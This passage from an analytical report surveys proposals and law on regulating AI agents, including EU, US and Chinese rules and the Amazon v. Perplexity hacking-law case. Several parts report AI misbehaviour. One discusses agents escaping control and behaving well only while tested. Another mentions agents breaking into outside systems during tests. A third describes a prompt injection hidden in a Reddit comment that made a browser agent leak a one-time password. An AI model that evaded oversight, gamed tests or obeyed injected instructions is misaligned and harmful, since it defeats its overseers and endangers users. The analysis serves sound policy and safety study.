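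The European Commission has so far explained little about how the Act applies to agents. *How will AI agents be regulated under AI Act* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, asked for clarification in September 2025, but the Commission still describes its views on agents as "only preliminary". The postponement gives it until December 2027 to say, for example, when an agent's growing memory becomes a substantial modification.

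The Commission can add new uses to Annex III without a new law, but only within the eight existing areas. It could add another kind of employment software, for example. An agent that shops, books travel or tidies a company's files fits none of the eight, so making it high-risk would take new legislation rather than guidelines or an addition to the annex by the Commission.

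## Proposals to forbid or license some agents, 2023 to 2026

The AI Act lets a company sell almost any agent that meets its conditions. Some researchers want stricter rules that would ban certain agents or require permission to build them. In 2023 most such proposals concerned powerful models in general. They called for safety standards, registration and reporting, because a model can develop dangerous abilities unexpectedly. Later proposals focused on agents.

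### A ban on long-term planners

The most direct proposal for a ban is in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), a Science article whose co-authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The proposal would forbid developers from building sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents". Such an agent is an algorithm designed to make plans and rank them by how well it predicts they will serve a given goal over a long period. The main example is an agent trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program receives numerical rewards and learns to choose actions that bring more of them.

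The argument has four premises.

1. An advanced agent trained to maximise its reward over a long period will be very good at doing so.
2. People can withhold the reward or switch the agent off, so the agent has a strong incentive to escape their control if it gets the chance.
3. Safety tests cannot reliably show whether a capable agent would take that chance.
4. Nobody knows how to build an agent that could escape human control but would decline to.

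An agent could be good at earning rewards without trying to seize control of them. Michael Cohen, the lead author, discussed this possibility in a September 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group. The argument assumes that the agent does not rule out getting more reward by tampering with the source. Cohen accepted that this assumption fits people less well, since many would refuse to enter a machine that gave them any experience they liked, and said nobody understands the brain well enough to explain why. This leaves a gap in the argument, because whatever prevents this result in human learning might also prevent it in machine learning. Cohen answered that an agent with an open mind about where rewards come from should perform better in a complicated world, which makes the danger plausible but not certain.

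The incentive also depends on the long planning period. Cohen has designed an agent that works with one person in a sealed room and seeks only the rewards it can earn before the door opens. It might understand how its actions could affect the outside world, but it would gain nothing by affecting it. Cohen conceded that this isolation would be inconvenient for some uses, so companies have little reason to choose the design voluntarily.

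The claim about testing is the strongest part of the case. To learn whether an agent would escape, testers can give it a real opportunity, which is dangerous, or a fake one, which a capable agent may recognise. An agent that knows it must pass a test before release has a reason to behave well until then. *Governance frameworks should address the prospect of AI systems* (2024), a press release about the article, describes such tests as "either dangerous or uninformative". Cohen warned that fake opportunities might work for years, and produce hundreds of papers, before failing on the first agent that recognised them as fake.

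Events have partly supported this. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that tests before deployment had missed unwanted behaviour in a model built to work alone for very long periods, and recommended limited, monitored use as a further check. Monitored use did reveal the behaviour, so developers can still learn from observation. But it also gives the agent a real opportunity to misbehave, and is safe only while the agent cannot escape permanently.

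It is easier to accept that nobody knows how to build a capable planner that would certainly decline to escape, since no developer can prove this of its own models. But ignorance does not always justify a ban. California let companies test driverless cars in stages without knowing how safe they were. However, the state could suspend Cruise's permit after an accident, whereas withdrawing an agent's licence would not stop it once it had escaped human control.

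### How the ban would work

A statute would need a measure of "sufficiently capable". In the interview, Cohen suggested listing the abilities an agent would need to escape human control, and estimating the resources and training needed to produce them. Systems trained with too little computing power to be dangerous would be exempt. Cohen gave a rough limit of ten to the power of "20 something" operations, or perhaps 30-something. The AI Act's threshold for systemic risk is 10²⁵ operations. Cohen and colleagues would also require reporting and would control the resources needed to build such agents, so that nobody could build one secretly. They did not think any system in April 2024 could threaten human existence, and said it was very difficult to predict when one could.

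Cohen would also exempt systems that only imitate people, because even very good imitators would be only about as competent as a person. Cohen called the chatbots of 2024 an "unholy hybrid", since most of their strength came from imitating human text, with some reinforcement learning added. But Cohen admitted that retraining an imitator towards another goal might make it much more capable, and might be easy. If so, someone could download a lawful model and turn it into a forbidden agent.

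A licence cannot prevent this once a developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, because nobody can recall the copies. The government would have to stop publication in advance. Cohen supported holding back the most dangerous models and compared releasing them for study to releasing pathogens into the wild. LawAI, a legal research institute, says published weights make rules harder to enforce but also keep a few companies from controlling the technology.

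A ban on agents above a high limit would at first disadvantage large firms, since only the richest companies can build such systems. It would later favour large firms, as critics often say regulation does, if regulators relaxed it for developers who could prove their agents safe, because large firms can best afford to collect the evidence.

A ban in one country might also benefit its rivals. Cohen suggested that the United States could restrict other countries' access to the necessary hardware, or sign treaties with them and verify compliance. Hardware controls can delay a country but may not stop one that makes its own chips, so a lasting ban would need treaties.

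The ban's most certain drawback is that it would eliminate some useful agents. Cohen acknowledged that it would cover some harmless systems and hoped that research would allow a narrower ban. The OpenAI model whose behaviour the company's tests had missed had also disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. Nobody in 2024 could say precisely what would be lost under a ban on long-term planning, but by 2026 it would clearly have prevented some valuable work.

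### What happened to the proposal

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and others still considered long-term planning especially dangerous. They took some comfort in people remaining better than AI at programming tasks that took more than a few hours, but that advantage had largely disappeared by July 2026. They also proposed an alternative, "Scientist AI", a system trained to explain events and estimate probabilities instead of pursuing goals.

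Scientist AI could also check an ordinary agent's proposed actions, according to a summary of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. This is easier to win support for than a ban because companies could keep their agents. In an online discussion of the paper, one commenter welcomed its direction but objected that it drew too sharp a line between agents and other systems. The commenter also expected the proposed safeguards to fail against systems with superhuman abilities, which the 2024 ban was meant to prevent.

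In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. Legislatures have instead adopted reporting duties. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, and LawAI lists a similar reporting duty in Illinois.

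The California and New York laws also cover some of the period before a model's release. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues explain in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that the laws require developers to plan for risks from their own use of a model. Anthropic used its Mythos Preview model internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, and a rule that applied only to sales would not have covered those weeks. But a duty to plan and report does not stop a company from building the agent.

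### A line at self-written code

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and two colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face divide AI systems into five levels according to how much the model controls.

| Level | What the model decides | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Everything about how the program runs |
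| Router | Which of several paths the program takes | How each function works |
| Tool call | Which function to run, and with what inputs | What functions the program can perform |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, and when to stop | What functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Nothing, once it is running |

Their case also has four premises.

1. At each higher level, people give up more control to the model.
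2. The risks to people increase as they give up control.
3. An agent that writes and runs its own code can override the limits people have set.
4. Full autonomy has no clear benefit that would justify this.

The scale describes software design well but omits what the software can access, so a regulator who used its levels alone would license the wrong programs. An agent that only calls functions its developer wrote could still delete a restaurant's records if one of those functions deletes files, while a fully autonomous agent on a disconnected computer could do much less harm.

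Mitchell and colleagues support the claim about risk by examining 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. Even a simple processor can give false information or seem human enough to win undeserved trust. When a model chooses tools, a factual mistake can make it choose the wrong one, and in a multi-step agent one error can cause others. An agent connected to a bank account could empty it. A stranger could hijack an agent and make it reveal confidential information.

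This analysis draws on research, marketing, surveys and news reports, and does not count accidents at each level of autonomy. It finds that autonomy increases both the benefits and the risks for some values, such as efficiency. The general claim is reasonable, but it does not show how much safer a multi-step agent is than a fully autonomous one.

The proposal draws the line at new code because developers control what code an agent at the four lower levels can run. They can, for example, block it from communicating with outsiders. An agent that writes its own code may create a security breach that its developers did not foresee.

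However, the paper defines full autonomy in two ways. Its table includes any model that creates and runs new code, while its text refers to code "beyond predefined constraints". The table's definition would forbid ordinary coding agents, which routinely run the code they write in order to test it. These are among the most useful agents, and Anthropic has said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company was adding to its own software in May 2026. The text's definition would allow coding agents as long as they stayed within limits, so the rule would in effect require limits that work.

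Mitchell and colleagues argue that people should keep some control over AI even if highly autonomous systems could help to solve climate change and hunger. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and people discovered the mistake by checking other warning systems. The example is a good reason to require human approval before an irreversible act, but a weaker reason to forbid a program that writes and tests a web page. The paper also noted that technology companies had refrained from releasing agents that could make purchases on their own, but Operator made such a purchase that same month, when it bought eggs for Geoffrey Fowler.

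### Measuring autonomy

A ban on autonomous agents needs a test of autonomy that regulators can apply. *Position* (2025) argues that the computing power used in training is a poor test, because many of an agent's abilities come from reasoning it does while running. It proposes regulating agents by the sequences of actions they take autonomously. An inspector could count the steps an agent takes without approval, but the count is a poor measure of danger, since one bank transfer can harm a user more than sorting 10,000 photographs. A developer could also shorten the sequence by adding approval requests that nobody reads. The GDPR's rule on decisions made "solely" by machine has a similar problem.

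In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) propose measuring the agency of the model itself. They treat agency as separate from intelligence, so a very intelligent system could have little agency. Its three properties are how rigidly a system keeps its preferences, how far it proceeds without asking, and how persistently it pursues a goal when its first attempts fail. They suggest that an agent in critical infrastructure should be persistent, for reliability, but neither rigid nor independent.

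The proposed method would train a probe, a simple statistical tool, to detect each property in the model's internal activity. A controller would then adjust that activity until the property reached a chosen level. Earlier researchers had used probes to detect and change how a chatbot represented its user's age, gender, education and wealth. Regulators could use the measurements to set different limits for different industries and a ceiling for all of them, and insurers could charge more for riskier agents.

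Boddy and Joseph acknowledge that their approach still needs testing. Persistence may be harder to isolate than a guess about someone's age, and nobody has shown how much of it is dangerous. Anyone with a model's weights could also increase its persistence again. The proposal is therefore a research programme that might one day make a ban workable, but a legislature could not use it yet.

### Identifiers and records

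Other proposals would let people build agents but make the agents traceable. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests unique identifiers that would link an action to an agent and to that agent's user, developer and deployer. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), by Alan Chan, Noam Kolt and colleagues, describes what such an identifier could contain. Chan and Kolt do not necessarily disagree with supporters of a ban, and Kolt also co-wrote the Science article.

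Each ID would belong to an "instance", which is roughly one user's session with an AI system. This would avoid the problem Allen and Widdison raised in 1996 of deciding which copy of a program to register. The ID would include or link to information such as the deployer's name, safety certificates and past incidents, much as an aircraft's tail number leads to its maintenance history. If one instance created others to do parts of a job, their IDs could point back to it, so an investigator could discover that hundreds of apparently separate messages had a single source.

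An attacker might alter an ID on its way to the recipient, forge one in a deployer's name, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Existing encryption and digital signatures can prevent much of this. Chan and colleagues recommend limited experiments, mainly where agents make payments or contact people. A payment service could accept fewer requests from agents without IDs, but should not block them entirely. That would preserve access for harmless agents, but also for criminals willing to work within the lower limit.

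*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that a service meant only for agents could easily require IDs, while a website that also serves people and ordinary programs would find it harder. Criminals could steal IDs or use them to choose whom to attack. In November 2025, an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) said it was too early to judge whether such schemes would be effective or practical on a large scale.

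A year later, *Law at the Speed of AI* argued that current protocols can show that an agent exists and has technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. It proposes a register that links every agent to a legal person, and advises organisations to admit only registered agents. The paper promotes its writers' own system, but the problem it describes is real. For example, a log might prove which program deleted the restaurant's invoices, but not whether the bookkeeper, the vendor or the model's developer should pay.

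Senator Warner's bill is more limited. It would require a consumer agent to keep records and to have its user's permission, which would be limited in scope and could be withdrawn at any time, according to The Regulatory Review. The US standards institute would identify technical standards for how agents prove their identity to online platforms.

### Agents that refuse illegal acts

Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors want agents for high-stakes work to refuse illegal actions, whereas records help mainly after something has gone wrong. They observe in *Law-Following AI* that the modern legal system addresses its commands to humans, even when it protects animals, and that agents can now do many of the things people do through a computer. They expect future agents to find the relevant law, keep up with changes and ask for help in difficult cases, so developers would not have to translate every statute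 into code.

This proposal does not depend on a definition of autonomy, because it restricts what an agent does. It would also protect the public from a dishonest principal, whom a loyal agent would otherwise serve. But it would not prevent mistakes that are legal, such as buying the wrong kettle, or that are usually not crimes, such as accidentally deleting a client's files. The agent would also face unsettled legal questions, such as whether it may enter a website that forbids agents. An agent that refused every doubtful request would be of little use, but one that took chances would sometimes break the law.

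Cohen and colleagues' argument about tests also applies here, because a sufficiently capable agent might obey the law only while it believed someone was checking. Developers can test obedience more confidently in less capable agents, but anyone who has an agent's weights can train that obedience away.

### Technical limits in place of new duties

Desai and Riedl argue in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025, final version 2026) that many of these fears ignore how online commerce works. An agent usually acts through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send another a request in a fixed format. The agent cannot buy anything unless the seller's program accepts the request and the bank's program approves the payment.

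In one hypothetical example, a historian asks an agent for books on an obscure theory and forgets to set a maximum price. A price war between two sellers' pricing programs has pushed the cheapest copy of one book up to $24 million. The agent orders it, but the card company declines the payment because it exceeds the historian's credit limit, so no new law is needed to prevent the purchase. The agent then reports that the order failed.

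The law professor Jonathan Zittrain warned that an agent might order a thousand pizzas, and he favours a sort of licence plate for agents. Desai and Riedl reply that criminals would ignore a licence plate, but they support building disclosure into agents so that a restaurant or hotel can decide whether to deal with one. They also criticise Kolt's proposals for making agents more visible as too vague for engineers to carry out.

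Their argument is convincing for very large mistakes, but a credit limit that blocks the purchase of a $24 million book will not block $31 worth of eggs. It also depends on agents using interfaces designed for programs. Mitchell and colleagues note that an agent that operates a screen as a person does can delete files or charge a stored card without setting off a warning. In 2026 some agents broke into outside systems during tests, so technical barriers do not always stop them.

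Desai and Riedl admit that present methods leave gaps, especially on loyalty. In its 2025 rules for its models, OpenAI approved of a shop's agent steering customers away from competitors' products when the shop told it to. Desai and Riedl want developers to train agents to avoid such conflicts of interest and to explain a plan before carrying it out. A user who asked for urgent delivery could then learn of the $150 charge in time to choose a cheaper service. An explanation would have helped the kettle buyer only if the agent had noticed the voltage.

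They also suggest that a statute could protect companies whose agents pass rigorous tests. This would work well for shopping agents, because a tester can compare what an agent bought with the other offers it found. It would work much less well for the agents that worry Cohen and colleagues, because such an agent might pass by recognising the test, and its company would still gain legal protection.

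## Whether a website may shut out a user's agent, 2025 to 2026

Website owners can also restrict an agent by refusing it access. eBay used trespass law to stop a price-comparison robot in 2000, and Ticketmaster used its terms of use and copyright law against ticket-buying software in 2007. In 2025 Amazon invoked the federal anti-hacking statute against an agent that its customers had sent.

### "Access" and "without authorization"

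The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, or goes beyond the access they have, and thereby obtains information. The offence is criminal, but a company can also sue if it lost at least $5,000 within a year, as Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* explains. The Act defines neither "access" nor "authorization", so courts have had to decide whose permission counts and what it covers.

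In Facebook v. Power Ventures (2016), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that Power had no authorisation to access Facebook once it had received a letter from Facebook telling it to stop, even though its users had given permission. Power ran a website where people could manage several social networks together. Its users let it into their Facebook accounts, and Power used the accounts to send invitations to their friends. Facebook sent the letter and blocked Power's internet address, so Power switched to new addresses. The court reasoned that a bank may throw out a visitor who arrives with a shotgun, even if a friend has lent him the key to a safe deposit box and allowed him to open it.

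In Van Buren v. United States (2021), a Georgia police sergeant took money to look up a license plate in a police database that he was entitled to use, but not for that purpose. The Supreme Court held that this did not violate the CFAA. It reasoned that the "gates" to each part of a computer are either up or down for a given person, and that a bad motive does not turn permitted entry into hacking. The Court did not decide whether a contractual ban can close a gate or whether that takes a technical barrier such as a password.

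The following year, in hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn, the Ninth Circuit held that copying profiles anyone could see without logging in was probably not access "without authorization". But as Ropes & Gray point out, the trial court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent injunction.

On the whole these cases seemed to favour Amazon. Its customers' accounts were behind passwords, and it had told the agent's developer to stay out, as Facebook had told Power.

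### How Comet shops

Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet. It runs on the user's computer, like Chrome, and has an optional agent called the Assistant. When a user asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon, it takes a screenshot of the browser and sends the image to Perplexity's servers. The servers work out what to do next and send back an instruction, such as to click on a product. The browser carries out the click, Amazon sends a new page, and the process repeats until the task is done.

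The Assistant communicates with Amazon only through the user's browser, with the user's login, so to Amazon it looks much like a person shopping. Browsers normally send each website a short text called a user-agent string, which names the browser. Perplexity could have used this string to announce that the Assistant was active, but chose not to. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), Amazon said that the string would have let it block the Assistant.

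### The complaint and the injunction

Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not allow Perplexity's AI products in its store. After the release, Amazon tried technical blocks and a cease-and-desist letter. On 4 November 2025 it sued under the CFAA and California's broader equivalent, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA). Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) reported Amazon's central accusation, that Perplexity failed to disclose when Comet was shopping for a real person. Semafor's *Perplexity cries bully over Amazon’s legal threats* added that Amazon was developing similar shopping tools.

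Perplexity called the threats bullying. In a statement quoted by Digital Commerce 360 (2025), it argued that companies "have no right to discriminate against users" based on which AI represents them, and that a user's agent works only for the user.

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies until the case is decided. According to the law firm WSGR, she thought the question was close. But she found that Amazon would probably prove that Perplexity had entered customers' accounts with their permission and without Amazon's, which was enough under Power Ventures. The order barred the Assistant from Amazon's site and required Perplexity to destroy the data it had collected.

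The order never took effect. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported on 17 March, the day the order was due to start, that the Ninth Circuit had paused it during Perplexity's appeal.

According to a Reuters report carried by Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung suggested at the June hearing, as an analogy, that the user might be handing Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then used to enter Amazon's computers. Judge John Hinderaker said that the 1986 law was "not really built" to consider AI, and asked whether an AI agent ever has intent.

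### The Ninth Circuit's reasoning

On 4 August 2026 the court cancelled the injunction. Judge Milan Smith's opinion reached the result in four steps.

1. To access a computer is to enter it, or to enter part of it such as a file or a database. This definition comes from Van Buren.
2. Perplexity's own computers never enter Amazon's, because only the user's browser exchanges data with Amazon.
3. Perplexity does not enter by means of the Assistant either. The CFAA applies to "whoever" gains access, which means a person, and the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The user is the one who gains access, with the tool's help.
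4. If the statute is ambiguous, the defendant gets the benefit of the doubt, because the same words also define a crime. Holding Perplexity liable would stretch a law against hacking, and could expose users to prosecution for helping Perplexity to get in.

The court also had to explain why Power Ventures did not decide the case. That opinion was mostly about authorisation and assumed that Power had gained access. Cooley add that Power's own systems had caused messages to appear on Facebook without passing through a user's machine. The judges also considered a 2022 case in which a browser extension collected data that Facebook had already sent to its users. They accepted that the Assistant does more than that extension did.

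The CDAFA claim failed for the same reason. California's law defines access more broadly, but liability still depends on which person gained access or caused it.

The third step is the least convincing. "Whoever" includes companies, so the fact that the Assistant is not a person shows only that some person or company must be responsible for what it does, not which one. If one person chooses the building and another moves a crane's levers, the fact that the crane is not a person does not show which of them is responsible. Perplexity was in the second person's position because its servers operated the Assistant.

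Amazon made a version of this point when it asked for a rehearing before 11 of the court's judges. MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* quotes Amazon's example of a user who types only "order paper towels". Perplexity's software then picks Amazon, presents the user's stored credentials and clicks through the secured pages. The user never chose to visit Amazon, so it is odd to say that only the user entered it. The court still left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

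The argument from criminal law is stronger, because prosecutors can use any reading of "access" that Amazon persuades a civil court to adopt. The ACLU's *Significant Internet Freedom Issues at Stake in Legal Battle* lists other tools that a broad reading could endanger, including ad blockers, price trackers, translation tools and screen readers for people with low vision. These tools also change how people use websites, sometimes against the owner's wishes. A judge would have trouble finding a basis in the CFAA's text for treating shopping agents more strictly than screen readers.

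The judges also found Amazon's evidence of harm unpersuasive. Amazon said that the Assistant might not choose the best price or product, which would make shopping on Amazon worse. The court considered this harm abstract because users who chose the Assistant would blame it rather than Amazon. It found limited evidence of a cybersecurity risk. It concluded that an injunction would reduce consumer choice and hold back a new technology.

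### What the court left open

The ruling is about who gained access. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) notes that the court did not decide whether Perplexity acted without authorisation or whether Amazon had lost $5,000. The court predicted only that Amazon would lose on the evidence so far, and the case went back to the trial court.

The judges also did not decide whether the answer would change if a company controlled its agent more closely or if an agent acted more independently. They said they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and they did not rule out tort claims such as trespass.

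Much depends on where the software runs. OpenAI's Operator, the agent that bought Geoffrey Fowler's eggs, worked in a browser on OpenAI's own computers. Its requests went directly from those computers to the shop, so a court could find that OpenAI gained access even though Perplexity did not. The shop would notice little difference, since both agents load the same pages and place the same order. WSGR advise developers to avoid direct connections between their computers and other companies' websites, which suggests that some will redesign their products to suit the ruling. A test based on whether the agent was acting for the user or for its developer would be closer to what people care about, but harder to apply.

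The position of users is also uncertain. If it is the user who gains access, then the user breaks the CFAA when that access is unauthorised. The court thought Congress was unlikely to have meant to make criminals of people who shop with an agent, but it avoided the problem by ruling only on the meaning of "access". A customer whose account Amazon has closed would be in a weaker position than one who has merely ignored a rule about agents.

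The law professor Eric Goldman raised the question of users' liability in a comment published with McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026). He also wondered how the ruling fits with Ticketmaster v. RMG, where the court held that the software's maker was probably liable even though brokers ran it. One answer is that the claims were different, and the August ruling leaves Amazon free to bring its own contract and copyright claims.

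### Amazon turns to contract law

In a footnote, the Ninth Circuit said that Amazon could still control access through its terms of service for users. Amazon soon relied on those terms to block Muse, a new AI assistant from Meta. The block began on 20 September, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the service. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a message that an unauthorised AI agent "violates Amazon's Conditions of Use, to which our customers have agreed".

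The next day Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Amazon accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted, and that Amazon was now relying more on contract law than hacking law. The accusation matters a good deal if the disputed statement concerns how the Assistant communicates with Amazon, because the August ruling rests on Perplexity's description of this.

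Amazon would be reluctant to sue its own customers for breaking its conditions, and it would struggle to prove what a single visit by an agent had cost it. In practice, the penalty is losing the account. To hold an agent's developer liable, Amazon would have to show that the developer had itself accepted the conditions, as RMG probably accepted Ticketmaster's by using its site, or had wrongfully led customers to break them.

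Amazon can also keep improving its technical blocks, which no court has told it to remove. The ruling protects Perplexity from one kind of lawsuit but does not give its users a right to be let in.

### Security, disclosure and user choice

Amazon has a reasonable case on security. An agent in a customer's account can see addresses and past orders and spend money. In August 2025, researchers at Brave, which makes a competing browser, showed that instructions hidden in a Reddit comment could make Comet's assistant open a user's email and give away a one-time password. A shop whose customers use such an agent may have to handle the complaints and refunds. The Ninth Circuit found Amazon's evidence thin, but that finding reflects what Amazon filed more than how safe these agents are.

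Amazon raised similar concerns about Meta's agent, Muse, saying that it did not identify itself while browsing and appeared to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta's launch announcement had said that passwords go into secure storage, where Muse can use them without seeing them. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a password in Meta's storage is still outside the control of Amazon and the customer.

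Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it thinks should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. California has required delivery platforms to get a restaurant's agreement since 2021. The comparison fits a company that lists Amazon's products and takes a cut. It fits less well when an agent follows one user's instructions, because such an agent resembles a person sent to collect a customer's pizza at least as much as it resembles a delivery app.

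Amazon also has a financial motive for blocking agents. It earned about $56 billion from advertising in 2024, much of it from sellers who pay to appear near the top of its search results, and an agent looking for the best price has no reason to favour those listings. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, describes the dispute as part of a larger fight over who will control the customer relationship. Amazon also told Business Insider that agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages, which some customers find useful, though others presumably use agents to avoid them.

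EFF, the digital-rights group, welcomed the ruling as correct about both the law and the technology. The group is right that a retailer should not be able to make it a federal crime to go against its commercial preferences. But that does not justify letting an agent pass for a human, because a retailer that knows a program is shopping can ask for confirmation of a large order or look for signs that somebody has hijacked the agent.

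An agent that identifies itself is currently easier to exclude. Perplexity had good reason not to identify its agent if Amazon would use the label to block it, and Amazon can cite the missing label as a reason for blocking. Congress could set a rule under which agents identify themselves and websites let them in, but a court that can only decide whether Perplexity broke the CFAA cannot.

### The AI AGENT Act

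Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, announced a bill proposing such a bargain on 21 July 2026, two weeks before the ruling. The Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act (S. 5051), or AI AGENT Act, would require large online platforms to admit registered agents. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027.

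*Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office, proposes that the FTC keep a registry of trusted agents. An agent would have to act in its user's best interests, protect sensitive personal information, and meet privacy and cybersecurity standards. Its provider would have to keep records and accept limits on how it uses people's data.

Drone owners register because flying without a number is illegal, whereas a provider would register to gain the right to enter platforms that would prefer to keep its agent out. That is a good incentive for companies such as Perplexity and Meta, but it would do little about criminals, who would keep pretending to be human customers.

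Europe has tried something similar in banking. Since 2018, the EU's second Payment Services Directive has required banks to let licensed companies see a customer's account or start a payment, if the customer agrees. These companies must identify themselves to the bank. Before that, many had logged in with the customer's password and read the screen, much as shopping agents do now. The directive shows that compulsory access can work with sensitive accounts, but also that companies can comply grudgingly. In 2020 the European Banking Authority published an opinion on the obstacles banks were creating, such as making customers prove their identity more often than necessary. Under a similar law, Amazon would also be tempted to make access slow for agents.

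It is more doubtful that the FTC could check whether agents are loyal. The registry can easily record who provides an agent, but to find out whether the agent serves its users, the FTC would have to examine how it chooses between products. Investigators could catch crude favouritism by making test purchases and seeing whether an agent keeps preferring sellers who pay its provider. It would be harder to detect a slight preference for a partner's products over others that are about equally good. Developers also update their models often, so test results may be of little use a month later.

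Platforms would have more reason to report a badly behaved agent than ticket sellers had to report bots, because the platforms did not want the agent in the first place. The FTC would therefore get many complaints and would need staff who could tell a real security problem from an excuse to shut out a competitor.

Registration may also suit big companies better than small ones. A programmer who runs a free agent at home may have no company to register, keep the records or answer to the FTC. If large platforms began to require registration, that programmer could have less access than under the August ruling.

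### One order of paper towels

Suppose a shopper tells an agent to order paper towels for less than $20. Amazon sells a suitable pack for $16 but lists a similar $19 pack above it because that pack's seller paid for the position. The cheapest pack at any other shop costs $18.

If the March injunction had taken effect, Comet's Assistant could not have bought anything from Amazon. The Assistant would have ordered the $18 pack elsewhere, or the shopper would have used Amazon directly and perhaps bought the first pack on the page. Amazon could still have allowed other agents on its own terms, including terms that favoured its advertisers. The shopper's account would have been safer from a hijacked agent.

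Under the August ruling, the Assistant can enter Amazon's site through the shopper's browser and buy the $16 pack, saving the shopper $2, without making Perplexity liable under the CFAA, at least on the facts the court considered. Amazon is still free to detect and block the Assistant, so the order may not go through. The shopper also breaks the Conditions of Use by using an agent, and risks losing an account that may hold years of orders and digital purchases.

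Under the AI AGENT Act, a registered agent would identify itself to Amazon, and Amazon would have to give it access. The agent would buy the $16 pack. If its provider had a secret deal with the seller of the $19 pack and the agent bought that instead, the provider would have broken its duty to the shopper, and its records might prove it. If the agent ordered 16 packs by mistake, the same records would show how it happened. The shopper, the provider and Amazon could still disagree about who should pay to return the extra 15.

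## Rules written for agents in 2026: China, Britain, Singapore and California

In 2026, while American judges applied a 1986 hacking law to shopping agents, a few governments published policies specifically about agents. Most of these policies are not yet binding.

### China's Implementation Opinions

On 8 May 2026, China's internet regulator, economic planning commission and industry ministry issued the Implementation Opinions on agents. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reports that the Opinions define an agent as an intelligent system capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction and execution. This definition is much narrower than the American definition of an "electronic agent".

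Much of the document promotes agents. It lists 19 uses for them, from factory scheduling to assisting courts, and supports a government target of more than 70% adoption of agents and similar applications by 2027. In a *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions* (2026), the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, also said it was concerned about privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control.

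Point 6 of the Opinions, translated in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, calls for clear boundaries between decisions only the user may make, decisions that need the user's authorisation, and decisions the agent may make by itself. Users must keep the right to know what an agent decides and to have the final say, and the agent must stay within its authorisation.

The Opinions do not specify which decisions belong to each kind. Buying something probably needs authorisation, but a user could give it for each order or once for a whole year. Authorisation also does not prevent every mistake, since the shopper who ended up with a useless kettle had authorised that sort of purchase. Having the final say helps the user little once an agent has sent a payment or deleted a backup.

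Point 11 divides agents by the field they are used in. In sensitive sectors and key industries, the internet regulator and the sector's regulator are to decide which uses to permit, and to apply measures such as filing (giving the authorities details of the product), testing and recalls. For entertainment and office work, the Opinions rely on companies to assess themselves and report information, and on platforms and industry bodies to set rules. Geopolitechs expects agents for medical diagnosis, financial risk control or government approvals to face the stricter treatment.

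The approach has the same gap as the EU's list of high-risk uses. An agent that does office work would get the lighter treatment even if it could erase a bookkeeper's client records. Recalls would work for agents that run on a developer's own servers, but not for copies that people have downloaded.

### Whether the Opinions bind companies

China's Opinions have no start date and set no fines. Under them, regulators are to apply filing, testing and recalls in accordance with existing laws and standards, so the power to enforce these measures must come from outside the Opinions. The lawyer Maggie Meng calls them a "policy document" in *Innovation & Regulation as Inseparable Objectives*, and Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* leaves them out of its list of China's administrative measures on AI.

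A later official notice also suggests that the Opinions do not impose enforceable security requirements. On 27 June, the Standardization Administration of China (2026) ordered work on a mandatory national standard for the basic security of agents and allowed 18 months for it, until about the end of 2027. There would be less need for this standard if the Opinions already imposed such requirements.

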